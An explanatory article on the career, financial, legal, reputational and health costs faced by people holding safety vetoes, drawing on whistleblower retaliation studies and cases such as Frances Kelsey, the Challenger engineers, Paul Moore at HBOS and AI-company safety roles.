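# Personal costs borne by individuals who exercise safety vetoes

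## What a safety veto is and why using it costs the holder

A safety veto is the formal power to stop or delay a project, product or decision because it is unsafe. The holder either refuses a sign-off that the project needs to go ahead or orders a halt to work already under way. Governments and companies give someone this power when the people running a project have strong reasons to finish it and others would suffer if it went wrong. Safety vetoes have long existed in aviation, medicine and offshore drilling, and some AI companies have introduced them in the last few years.

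A safety veto gives its holder the formal power to stop a project by refusing to approve it. A refusal tends to anger people who have some control over the holder's salary, relationships with colleagues and reputation. A holder who expects this may approve something they believe to be unsafe, and outsiders will probably never learn that the veto failed. Anyone who designs such a post, takes one or has to judge whether one works therefore needs a rough idea of how a refusal could harm the holder and who would cause the harm.

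### Veto-holders and whistleblowers

A veto-holder has the formal power to stop an activity, which a whistleblower who reports wrongdoing or danger lacks. In *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Near and Miceli defined whistleblowing as the disclosure by present or former members of an organisation of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act on it. *The Sound of Silence*, a research review from Canada's public sector integrity commissioner, calls this perhaps the most frequently used definition. Near and Miceli add that the whistleblower "lacks the authority to change the organization's activities" and so must rely on informal power.

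The distinction between veto-holders and whistleblowers is not always clear. Internal auditors and ombudsmen may have an official duty to report what they find but no power to stop it. Near and Miceli mention a US Defense Department auditor who complained of an involuntary transfer after reporting price-gouging by a contractor for aircraft parts. They count him as a whistleblower, even though reporting was his job. A veto-holder can also become a whistleblower. If someone higher up goes ahead despite the refusal (an override), the holder has no authority left over the matter and can only tell somebody else.

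The distinction between veto-holders and whistleblowers matters because most measured rates of retaliation, meaning harm done to a person because they refused or reported, are for whistleblowers. A potential whistleblower can usually stay quiet without leaving a record, but a veto-holder has to decide whether to sign, and a signature stays in the file, so giving in also carries a personal risk.

The main kinds of holder are these:

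- A regulator's reviewer examines an application, for a new drug say, and can withhold the approval that the company needs before it may sell.
- A delegated engineer is an employee of a company such as Boeing who approves work there on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA); the official term, which the FAA's *N 8100.19* uses, is a unit member under an Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA.
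- A clinical trial monitor sits on an independent committee that reads a trial's results as they come in and can call for the trial to stop, though formally the sponsor often has the last word.
- A board member may share a veto with other directors, as at OpenAI, where the Safety and Security Committee and the full board can delay the release of a model until the company has dealt with safety concerns.
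- A worker with stop-work authority can halt a task on the spot, and under the US offshore oil and gas rules that FindLaw reproduces, operators must give this power to all personnel, "without fear of reprisal", for imminent dangers such as death or serious injury.
- A safety lead at an AI company approves or blocks the development and release of models, which under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the job of a Responsible Scaling Officer.

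These people do not face equal personal risk. A delegated engineer is paid by the company whose work they check. Anthropic's officer is an employee and makes the final decision jointly with the chief executive, so refusing means disagreeing with the head of the company. The policy promises protection from retaliation, but that promise is for staff who report breaches rather than for an officer who refuses. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, has a career outside the company as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University (Fortune, 2025). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the same committee in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Publishing that view under their own name would have been riskier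 for someone who depended on the company for a living.

### Five kinds of cost

The costs fall into five groups, and the employer is behind only some of them.

| Cost | What it looks like | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Career | Dismissal, demotion, an unwanted transfer, no offers from other firms | The employer, then other employers in the same industry |
| Money | A withheld raise or bonus, lost benefits or shares, months without pay | Mostly the employer |
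| Legal exposure | A suit for damages, a claim of breach of confidence, a prosecution | The company that lost by the refusal, its shareholders, the employer, the state |
| Reputation | A name for being obstructive, disloyal or careless | Managers, the industry, the press, people who wanted the product |
| Social life and health | Exclusion, abuse, lost friendships, strain and poor sleep | Colleagues and friends; the strain follows from all the rest |

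Career and financial costs are the easiest to write into law because an employer usually imposes them through a formal, dated act. A 1977 US coal-mining regulation, in eCFR's *Protection of Employees*, lists firing, suspension, transfer, demotion, and the denial or reduction of wages and benefits. It also lists coercion by promises of benefits, since an employer can pressure someone with rewards as well as threats.

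Some of the legal risk comes from the employment contract. A non-disparagement clause, for instance, forbids former staff to criticise the company, so those who explain their refusal in public risk a legal claim. Anthropic has committed not to use such clauses in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns.

Social costs are much harder to legislate against, though Congress has tried to do so for delegated engineers. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, defines interference as "blatant or egregious" statements or behaviour, such as harassment, beratement or threats, that a reasonable person would take as an attempt to sway the engineer's work. It also covers giving the engineer other duties that conflict with the safety role. The official text at GovInfo provides for civil penalties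 against individuals who interfere, and requires engineers at makers of large transport aircraft to promptly report any interference to an office inside the company. The statute therefore covers pressure applied before a decision, which a ban on retaliation might miss. But the bar is high. Screaming at an engineer probably meets it, while no longer inviting the engineer to team lunches does not.

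Facts about reputational costs are the hardest to establish, because an employer normally gives a reason for a dismissal, and that reason may damage the person's reputation and may also be a pretext. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said that they had mishandled sensitive information; the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's phrase for it. An outsider can't tell from the two statements who is right, but either way the three lost their jobs and have been publicly accused of carelessness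 or worse.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni also show the difference between reporting and deciding. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they addressed their complaint to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies, on the grounds that those bodies were responsible for overseeing safety.

### The visible delay and the invisible accident

Someone who uses a safety veto can suffer for doing a job that the organisation deliberately created, largely because of what people can see afterwards.

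When an engineer refuses to approve a part, the delivery is late, someone has to pay for the delay, and the engineer's name is on the refusal. This is true whether the part would have failed or lasted thirty years. An accountant can work out the cost of the delay, but not the cost of an accident that never happened. Even an engineer who was right will struggle to prove it, because the only conclusive test was to put the part into use. Most risky approvals, by contrast, turn out fine, and when one doesn't, the failure may come years later, with responsibility shared among a dozen people who signed the file.

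OpenAI made a delay of this kind public in September 2026, when it held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers could see that a product was missing, but not what it would have done if released. This asymmetry is worst for a holder who refuses alone and by name. OpenAI presented the hold as its own choice, so no one employee had to answer for it in public.

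Critics of drug regulators have long argued the opposite, that reviewers have every reason to delay. Patients who die waiting for a good drug mostly never learn that it would have saved them, while the victims of a bad drug appear in the newspapers. Both arguments can be right, because the pressure on a veto-holder depends on who can hurt them. Manufacturers feel a delay at once, while the press and legislators react to accidents. A delegated engineer works among people who lose money from a delay. A civil servant at a drug agency is further from those people and closer to the legislators who hold hearings after a scandal. Not every veto-holder is therefore under pressure to approve, and some probably refuse too often.

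### A rule for when a holder refuses

A short formula puts these pressures together. Let *m* be what approving against their own judgement would cost the holder, which includes a bad conscience and the chance that an accident will one day lead back to their signature. Let *g* be any credit they get for refusing, *q* the chance that someone punishes them for it, and *L* what they lose if that happens. Approving costs the holder *m*. Refusing brings in *g* and costs, on average, *q* times *L*. The holder refuses when refusing is the better of the two, that is, when

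*m* + *g* > *qL*

Suppose the holder gets no credit for refusing (*g* = 0) and *m* is 50,000 dollars (all the figures here are invented). If the chance of punishment is 0.8 and the loss *L* is 60,000, the expected loss is 48,000, slightly less than *m*, so the holder refuses. If *L* rises to 100,000, the expected loss becomes 80,000 and the holder approves something they think is unsafe. If the chance of punishment then falls to 0.4, the expected loss drops to 40,000 and the holder refuses again. With *L* at 100,000, the holder refuses when the chance of punishment is below one half. Credit could also lead the holder to refuse, but at a punishment chance of 0.8 it would have to be worth more than 30,000, which is unlikely because the avoided accident is invisible.

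The formula has no separate term for harm to the public. Whether the unsafe product might injure one person or kill three hundred affects the decision only by changing *m*, through the holder's conscience or fear of blame. The formula predicts what a holder will do, not what they ought to do.

Both *q* and *L* are the holder's own estimates, and other people's experience can shift them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that staff could no longer tell which conduct might get them fired. This is weak evidence about the mood at OpenAI because they are a party to the dispute, but one dismissal can plausibly raise *q* for everyone who hears about it.

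Common protections lower either *q* or *L*. Anonymity lowers *q* because an angry manager does not know whom to punish. A committee lowers *q* for each member by putting several names on the refusal. Indemnity, a promise by the organisation to pay legal costs and damages, lowers *L*. Job security reduces the chance of dismissal, often the largest item in *L*, but does not prevent smaller punishments. Some of these protections can also lower *m*, which makes them less effective. A committee, for example, spreads the blame for a bad approval as well as the blame for refusing.

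Near and Miceli used a similar formula for whistleblowers, in which people weigh the likelihood of each outcome by how much they want or fear it. Unlike *m* + *g* > *qL*, their formula includes whether acting will do any good. They cite a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which was sent to 12,000 randomly selected federal employees and answered by about 65% of them. About 80% of the respondents put effectiveness among their two most important motives for reporting, and only about 40% put protection from retaliation there. Two separate 1983 studies, which Near and Miceli also cite, found that willingness to complain again was associated with a perceived change in managers' attitudes but not with retaliation. People may flatter themselves when they describe their motives, and these were people reporting wrongdoing, not veto-holders, whose refusal normally does stop the project.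 Still, the finding probably applies where overrides are common, because a holder who expects to be overridden may see little reason to accept the personal consequences of refusing.

The formula accounts poorly for duty. One could treat duty as a very large *m*, but some people would refuse at any value of *L*. Anger fits even worse, because in the formula a bigger threat always makes approval more likely, while some holders become more determined to refuse when somebody threatens them. An organisation with such holders may get refusals from them without giving them any protection. But it can't count on finding such people, and the next holder may well weigh what they stand to lose.

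## What studies of whistleblowers show about the size of the costs

Veto-holders are few and most disputes over a refusal stay private, so how much they stand to lose is hard to measure directly. Studies of whistleblowers give rough values for *q*, the chance of punishment, and *L*, the loss that follows. The findings range from ruined careers to an income loss of less than a tenth, and much of that variation comes from who was in each sample.

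### How often employers retaliate

Surveys of ordinary employees give the lowest rates. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US non-profit once called the Ethics Resource Center, asks workers who have reported misconduct whether they suffered retaliation. In the United States, the share who said they had rose from 15% to 22% in two years, according to IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012). It was 22% again in 2013 and 44% in the ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). Worldwide, Jaclyn Jaeger reports, it was 46% in both 2020 and 2023. The 2012 figures covered snubs from colleagues as well as pay cuts, so they include both mild and serious retaliation. Part of the US rise may come from changes in the survey or in what people call retaliation, since it seems unlikely that managers' behavior worsened so much in a few years.

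*Trust @Work* (2026), the newest US survey, reports that about a third of more than 1,000 American participants feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. It comes from Outten & Golden, an employment law firm with an obvious interest in the subject. Fear matters here because *q* in the formula is the holder's own estimate. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative asked about questioning management's decisions, which is closer to what a veto-holder does, and only just over half of employees worldwide thought it would not bring retaliation.

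Seniority does not seem to protect people from retaliation. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, an international survey from 2024, four in ten board members had faced retaliation for reporting misconduct or had seen it happen to someone else, compared with 16% of employees. Board members probably hear about more cases than employees do, so this doesn't show that they are punished more often. But 43% of them had also kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees.

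Rates are higher among people whose complaints ended in court. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied lawsuits under the US False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. They obtained court documents for 1,926 of 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012. In these documents, 897 employees who had first complained internally described how the company reacted. Of these, 61% said the company ignored the problem, and only 6% reported an internal investigation.

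Dey and colleagues report firing in more than a third of cases, harassment in 16%, threats in 10%, demotion in 6% and no retaliation in 21%. These are shares of 1,355 reactions, and one employee could report several, so they understate both the share of employees who were fired and the share who faced no retaliation. Companies fired 505 of the 897 employees (56%), while 275 (31%) described no retaliation. All of these figures come from the plaintiffs' own complaints, and people who are suing a company have a reason to make its conduct look as bad as possible.

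People who exposed very large frauds fared worse still. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, collected 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than 750 million dollars in assets. They read roughly 800 news articles on each case to identify who first exposed it. Their analysis of employees covers 27 cases. Of the 17 employees whose names became public, 14 (82%) alleged that they were fired, resigned under duress or had their duties significantly changed. The other 10 employees (37%) are unnamed in the paper's detailed list, although its introduction puts the anonymous share at 45%.

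With only 17 people, each one accounts for about six percentage points of the result, and their outcomes varied widely. Jim Alderson, who exposed the hospital company Quorum, lost his job, moved through five towns in ten years and eventually received $70 million from a lawsuit. Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of ICG, forced the company to disclose its problems, left within a month and was running another company within a year. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, is the most similar to a safety veto-holder, because his case grew out of an attempt to maintain safety standards. He alienated his co-workers and later said he wouldn't do it again.

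### Income and careers

Dey and colleagues again provide the most careful estimate of lost income. They ran background checks on 1,168 whistleblowers but based this estimate on only 86 at listed companies, each paired with a colleague of similar age and position at the same firm. Compared with these colleagues, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3% lower in the year after the suit and 8.6% lower over ten years, or about 5,500 to 6,500 dollars a year. Among the full 1,168, average income barely changed between the year before the suit (75,592 dollars) and the year after (75,556), so a study without paired colleagues could easily have found no loss.

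Dey and colleagues did not have people's salaries, so they measured income as the median income of the census tract, a small neighbourhood, where each person lived. This measure changes mainly when somebody moves house. An engineer who loses half her pay but keeps her house shows no loss, and one who takes an equally good job in a cheaper town appears poorer. Since people tend to draw on savings before they sell a house, the measure probably misses much of the early damage. Court records of debt also suggest early damage. In the first year, whistleblowers were 7.7 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to face a court judgment for money or a lien, a creditor's legal claim on their property. Over five and ten years the difference was about two points. Bankruptcies did not rise.

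In an earlier summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey and colleagues wrote that rank-and-file employees bore most of the costs and that managers largely escaped them. The 2021 paper revises this. Middle managers' income was about 8% lower over ten years, close to the 9.5% for rank-and-file employees, and middle managers had most of the extra debts. Senior managers showed no loss of income, but there were only six, and none is known to have gone straight to a job as good as the old one.

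The whistleblowers' career histories look better than the rate of firing might suggest. Dey and colleagues found 89 of them on a professional networking site. These 89 had an average gap of 1.1 years before their next job. That job was equal to or better than the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. The most recent job, which began an average of eight years after the suit, was equal or better for 58%, although 42% had changed industry. This sample probably underrepresents people who never worked again, since they have little reason to keep a profile on such a site.

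Kenny and Fotaki's *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies* reports much worse outcomes. They surveyed 92 whistleblowers in 2018 and interviewed 58, most of them in the United States and Britain. They found these people through advocacy groups and personal contacts, and accepted only those who were no longer in their role because they had spoken up. Employers had dismissed 63% of those surveyed. Respondents who spent time out of work were out for three and a half years on average, about three times the gap in Dey and colleagues' career profiles. Of the 77 who answered a question about blacklisting, only 29% said they had not been blacklisted. Sixty people gave their earnings from before and after speaking up, and 40 of them earned less afterward, 9 the same and 11 more.

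Their expenses rose as well. Of the 40 people who gave figures for legal costs, ten had spent more than about 130,000 dollars, including two who had spent over 1.3 million. Retraining cost those who tried it about 21,000 dollars on average. About 40% of those who estimated their time had spent more than 1,000 hours on their case, roughly half a working year. In a later article, *The Costs and Labour of Whistleblowing* (2023), Kenny and Fotaki treat these hours as a kind of labour that people often have to do on a reduced income. Lost earnings and new expenses together averaged about 285,000 dollars per person, and about 635,000 among those who reported a loss of earnings.

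### Health and family

Measurements of mental health come from even smaller groups. In 2018 van der Velden and colleagues published a study of 27 Dutch whistleblowers, using standard, validated questionnaires. About 45% had mental health problems at clinical levels, such as anxiety or depression, according to Tilburg University, where the study took place. About 80% reported very negative effects on work and wages, and almost half reported such effects on family life. The university's summary, *Whistleblowers often suffer from severe psychological problems* (2018), suggests that many of the problems are chronic.

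The 45% figure represents 12 of 27 people. Even if the sample had been random, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 28% and 63%. The sample was not random, because all 27 had gone to an inspectorate, the media or another outside body after complaining internally without effect. The study therefore left out anyone whose employer fixed the problem.

Some of the 27 would presumably have been unwell anyway. *Prevalence and nature of workplace bullying and harassment*, a study of a random sample in England, gives a rough baseline. Common mental disorders, which include depression and anxiety, affected 13% of people who reported no bullying at work and 29% of those who reported bullying in the past year. The two studies used different measures, so one can't subtract one rate from the other. The comparison still makes it plausible that bullying accounts for much of the harm to whistleblowers.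 But it doesn't show whether bullying made people ill or whether people who were already ill attracted or noticed more of it.

Kenny and Fotaki asked people directly what had caused changes in their health. Two thirds of respondents said their mental health had worsened, about as many said the same of their physical health, and all respondents linked the changes to speaking up. Interviewees also described strained families and broken marriages.

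Dey and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful social cost, as measured by divorces, traffic violations and criminal records. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the records must miss most divorces. Not every US state makes divorce filings public, and the background checks found a divorce for only 0.5% of the 1,168 whistleblowers in the ten years after the suit, far below the share of Americans who divorce in a decade. Dey and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not observe depression or anxiety. Their result makes a large rise in arrests or reckless driving unlikely, but these records would not show lost friendships at work or years of poor sleep.

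### Why the studies disagree

Studies report different levels of harm mainly because they select people differently. Dey and colleagues cite reviews of complaints by two US advocacy groups, in which more than half of the complainants said they lost their jobs and over 90% described reprisals or threats. Across these reviews and the other studies, reported harm is greater when the criteria for inclusion come closer to requiring that something went badly wrong.

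| Source | Who is in the sample | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| ECI surveys, United States and worldwide | Employees who said they had reported misconduct | 44% to 46% met some retaliation |
| Dey and colleagues | 897 employees who complained internally and then sued | 69% met some retaliation; companies fired 56% |
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed major frauds | 82% alleged dismissal, forced resignation or altered duties |
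| Reviews by advocacy groups | People who complained to the groups | Over 90% met reprisals or threats |
| Kenny and Fotaki | 92 people out of their role because they spoke up | All of them, by design |

In an invented example, 1,000 people report misconduct and 200 of them suffer badly for it. If 30% of those 200 contact an advocacy group but only 1% of the other 800 do, the group hears from 60 people who suffered badly and 8 who did not. Its staff would accurately report that 88% of the whistleblowers they meet have suffered badly, although the rate among all 1,000 is 20%. *The mental health effects of whistleblowing* (MacLennan, 2024) draws on years of work with whistleblowers and concludes that retaliation destroys their lives and mental health in most cases. That may well be true of the whistleblowers MacLennan met, but they may not be representative of whistleblowers in general.

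Kenny and Fotaki suspect a bias in the opposite direction. The people they reached through advocacy groups may have had better support than others, in which case the true costs would be higher. This may be true of people who have lost their role, the only group Kenny and Fotaki set out to describe, but it does not justify applying the study's averages to everyone who speaks up.

Court cases have a selection problem too, because they include only disputes serious enough for someone to file suit. Dey and colleagues also miss some of the people who kept their jobs, because some whistleblowers who still work for the company have persuaded a judge to keep their suits sealed.

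The income estimates also measure different parts of the formula *m* + *g* > *qL*. Dey and colleagues average over whistleblowers whether or not their employers punished them, so their figure is closer to *qL*, the expected loss. Kenny and Fotaki studied only people who had already suffered, so their figure is an estimate of *L*. Dey and colleagues' figure of 6,500 dollars a year comes to 65,000 over ten years. If 69% of whistleblowers met retaliation and the whole loss fell on them, each lost about 94,000. That is a third of Kenny and Fotaki's average of 285,000, but a few very large losses raise that average. Only 42% of their respondents reported a total above about 130,000 dollars, so the typical respondent probably lost less than that. The two studies may therefore disagree less about the typical loss than their headline figures suggest. This calculation is too crude to base a compensation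 fund on, partly because Dey and colleagues' figure leaves out legal fees and medical bills.

The average loss may be a poor guide for someone deciding whether to take a post, because most people can survive losing 8% of their income but far fewer can survive legal bills of over a million dollars. A cautious person may give the small chance of such bills more weight than it has in the average.

### What carries over to a veto-holder

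The figures for *L* probably apply fairly well to people who exercise safety vetoes, because losing a job in a specialised industry does about as much harm whether the dispute began with a report or a refusal. The figures for the chance of punishment are much harder to apply to vetoes.

Unlike some whistleblowers, a veto-holder is always identifiable, at least to the people running the project. More than a third of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' cases protected themselves by staying unnamed, but someone who withholds a signature from a form can't do that. Dyck and colleagues also point out that employees who expect the worst tend to keep quiet, so the costs that researchers observe are lower than the average employee would face. A veto-holder can't avoid the riskiest cases by keeping quiet. For both reasons, rates from whistleblowers could be too low for veto-holders.

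A single refusal, however, usually provokes a company much less than an accusation of fraud. A company that loses a False Claims Act case can owe three times the government's losses, while a refused sign-off may delay it by a week. The risk to a veto-holder comes more from repetition. About 97% of the employees in Dey and colleagues' data made only one allegation, but a reviewer may refuse twenty times in a career. If each refusal carried an independent 5% chance of retaliation, the chance of facing retaliation at least once would be 64%. Refusals are unlikely to be independent, though, because managers may get used to them, or may put up with several and then decide that the reviewer is the problem.

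The record of auditors suggests that veto-holders may suffer for objecting even though they are paid to do it and nobody can reasonably call it disloyal. An auditor examines a company's accounts and can withhold approval, but until a 2002 reform, US auditors were appointed by the company's management. Dyck and colleagues found 16 cases in which the auditor revealed the fraud. Half of these auditors lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% at companies where someone else revealed the fraud and 5% at large companies in general. The auditors who spoke up did not win significantly more new clients either. Approving too much could be safer. After the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended a partner at the audit firm Arthur Andersen for improper conduct in the Waste Management case, the firm promoted the partner.

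Journalists who exposed frauds did better. A year later, none of the 17 whom Dyck and colleagues traced had moved to a lower job, and 18% had moved up. Among similar journalists at the same outlets, 12% had moved down and 10% had moved up. The sample is small, but the contrast makes sense because a newspaper gains from a scoop, whereas an auditor is paid by the company that the bad news hurts. A delegated engineer on a manufacturer's payroll is in much the same position as the auditor.

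## What happened to people whose job was to say no

The careers of a drug reviewer, two rocket engineers, a bank's risk manager and a senior regulator help show who turns against a veto-holder after a refusal, and when, which the averages from studies of whistleblowers don't. These cases are poor evidence of how often punishment happens, though, because people usually become famous for refusing only when something dramatic follows.

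### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1960. A month later her supervisors gave her an application to sell a sleeping pill, thalidomide, which they expected to be easy to review. In an oral history published by the FDA, she explained that a company could start selling its drug sixty days after applying unless the agency objected, so a drug was approved if the reviewer did nothing. To veto thalidomide, Kelsey had to send a letter under her own signature listing what was missing from the application, and do so again if the company resubmitted it and gaps remained.

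Kelsey first objected that the evidence on thalidomide was poor. The American applicant, Richardson-Merrell, had sent about thirty doctors' reports, many of which were more like testimonials than studies. The chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed other parts of the file also found gaps. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time. The company had not mentioned this side effect to her. She reasoned that such a drug might also harm a foetus exposed to it for months, and asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Richardson-Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy.

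Richardson-Merrell wrote to Frances Kelsey, telephoned her, and complained to her superiors at the Food and Drug Administration, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). The company wanted thalidomide on sale before Christmas, when sedatives sold best. Its representative thought one of her letters slightly libellous, and in September 1961 it brought its own investigators to a meeting that she remembered as an ordeal. But the company had no say over her salary or her next post. Kelsey also had an offer from the National Institutes of Health when she took the job, so she could probably have found work elsewhere.

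Kelsey worried about the effect of such pressure on reviewers. In a memo to FDA officials, she warned that "another alternative to quitting might be to yield to the pressure". She was told that pressure went with the job, and she said later that an experienced bureaucrat would not have written the memo. According to a review of Warsh's biography *Frances Oldham Kelsey, the FDA, and the Battle Against Thalidomide*, she had to defy her own superiors as well as drug companies. Kelsey's own account is kinder to the agency, but she still worked there when she gave it.

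On 30 November 1961, Richardson-Merrell told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Kelsey admitted she was very surprised, because she had asked about pregnancy on theoretical grounds. Her veto had not kept the drug out of the country entirely. The company had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for testing. The FDA found about seventeen affected children in the United States, roughly half of them exposed to tablets from overseas.

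In August 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey the highest award for a federal civil servant. Senator Estes Kefauver's group, which wanted a stricter drug law, had put her name forward after the year's list was public. She later headed the FDA branch that decided whether companies could begin testing new drugs on people, and retired in 2005 at 90, according to The Independent.

### Allan McDonald, Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

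Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters for NASA. McDonald managed the booster project and represented the company at the launch site. Boisjoly, an expert on the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster's joints, could only argue his case. Thiokol itself nearly had a veto, because George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said the day before the launch that he would not go ahead against the company's recommendation.

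In a telephone conference on the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight. The forecast for the next morning was about 26 degrees. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch limit at the last minute. By his own account, he may also have said that such a limit could mean waiting until April.

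Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer for about half an hour. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that a senior vice president asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and the company recommended launching. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it tried to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. NASA's staff had in effect reversed the burden of proof, and that was enough to defeat the objection without anyone threatening an engineer's job.

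McDonald refused to sign the launch recommendation, according to the U.S. Army's *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster*, and a GPB radio report adds that Thiokol executives signed it instead. Mulloy disputed part of this, testifying that he knew of nobody asking McDonald to sign and that another manager, Joseph Kilminster, signed all such papers. Either way, McDonald's refusal did not stop the launch. He kept arguing with NASA's staff and told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the motor's tested range. That fear is part of *m*, the cost of approving. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

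McDonald and Boisjoly seem to have faced retaliation for telling investigators that they had opposed the launch, rather than for opposing it. At a commission hearing, McDonald raised his hand and disclosed that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. Boisjoly gave a commission member his memos. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly wrote that the company cut him off from NASA from mid-March while its managers assured him that he was important to the redesign of the joints. Ed Garrison, who ran Thiokol's aerospace group, reproached him for airing the company's dirty laundry. The Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* reports that Garrison told two senators the company had not meant the men's transfers as punishment.

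More than thirty senators protested the transfers, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation. Representative Edward Markey introduced a House resolution threatening to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. KPBS (2021) reported that the company relented, promoted McDonald to vice president and put him in charge of the redesign. He stayed at the company until 2001. Boisjoly insisted in the late 1980s that McDonald had only got his old job back and was not heading the redesign. McDonald may have been promoted later, which would explain part of the contradiction.

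Boisjoly did much worse, although the same politicians had taken his side. Thiokol officially restored his contact with NASA, but some colleagues felt the testimony was damaging the company, and he found the place unbearable. He went on sick leave in July 1986 and never returned. He later received 60% of his former salary as disability pay, which was due to end in January 1989. Congress could use a valuable contract to get someone's position back, but it had no comparable way to change how people treated him at work.

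Being overruled was painful in itself. Bob Ebeling was another Thiokol engineer who had tried to stop the launch. Michigan Public (2026) describes him driving to the company's site that morning, beating his hands on the dashboard and saying that everyone was going to die.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore, a barrister, became head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS in 2002. He oversaw the executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, and reported to the chief financial officer, according to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*. He could warn the board but apparently could not block a loan or a sales campaign, so he barely counts as a veto-holder.

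Moore told the board that the bank was going too fast and should slow down. StrategicRISK's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast* quotes his later evidence to Parliament, in which he compared the job to being "a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker". He also alleged that executives had threatened and sworn at colleagues investigating risks, according to News Sniffer's *HBOS executives 'threatened' colleagues who questioned risk-taking*.

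The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed Moore in November 2004 by Moore's account, though some reports give 2005. Crosby told a parliamentary commission that Moore's job had become redundant. Moore replied in The Herald that this was impossible, because the regulator required every bank to have someone in that role. That requirement is a good reason to suspect a pretext but doesn't prove it, since a bank can keep a required role and give it to somebody else. As with the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, the two sides gave incompatible reasons for the dismissal.

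HBOS nearly collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Lloyds rescued it, and the merged group received £17 billion of taxpayers' money, The Independent reported. The collapse supports Moore's general warning that HBOS was growing too fast, but it doesn't prove that the bank failed for the reasons he gave. People took him seriously only about four years after he left the job. When his evidence became public in February 2009, Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the FSA, and he later gave up his knighthood. Moore died in 2020, according to Wikipedia's *Paul Moore (banking manager)*.

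### Vinay Prasad and Sarepta's gene therapy

Peter Marks lost his post as head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines and gene therapies after a conflict with the health secretary over vaccine policy, according to Asianet Newsable. Vinay Prasad took over the centre in May 2025.

In July 2025, Prasad and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, its gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Two teenagers treated with Elevidys had died, as had a participant in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy. Sarepta refused at first and then gave in. The conservative commentators Laura Loomer and Rick Santorum campaigned against Prasad, and he left at the end of the month (Bloomberg Law, *FDA's Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta*, 2025). Makary kept his job.

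There are at least three explanations for Vinay Prasad's departure from the FDA. Bloomberg Law's account stresses the campaign. The health department said Prasad did not want to be a distraction and wanted to spend more time with his family, according to pharmaphorum's *Vinay Prasad abruptly departs from the FDA*. The Niche's *Why sudden Vinay Prasad departure from FDA is about more than Sarepta* points to his mishandling of the decisions on Elevidys. The agency had changed course quickly. After news of another patient's death, it opened an investigation on a Friday, concluded the following Monday that Elevidys was not the cause, and recommended resuming shipments for patients who could still walk, according to BioSpace's *Prasad Out at CBER Following Sarepta Rollercoaster and Conservative Criticism*. The campaign and the mishandling could both have mattered, since a quick reversal gives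 critics something to attack.

It is harder to say whether Prasad was right about Elevidys. The FDA concluded that the therapy had not caused one of the deaths, but it did not rule this out for the earlier ones. When Prasad resigned, the agency was still keeping the pause in place for patients who could not walk.

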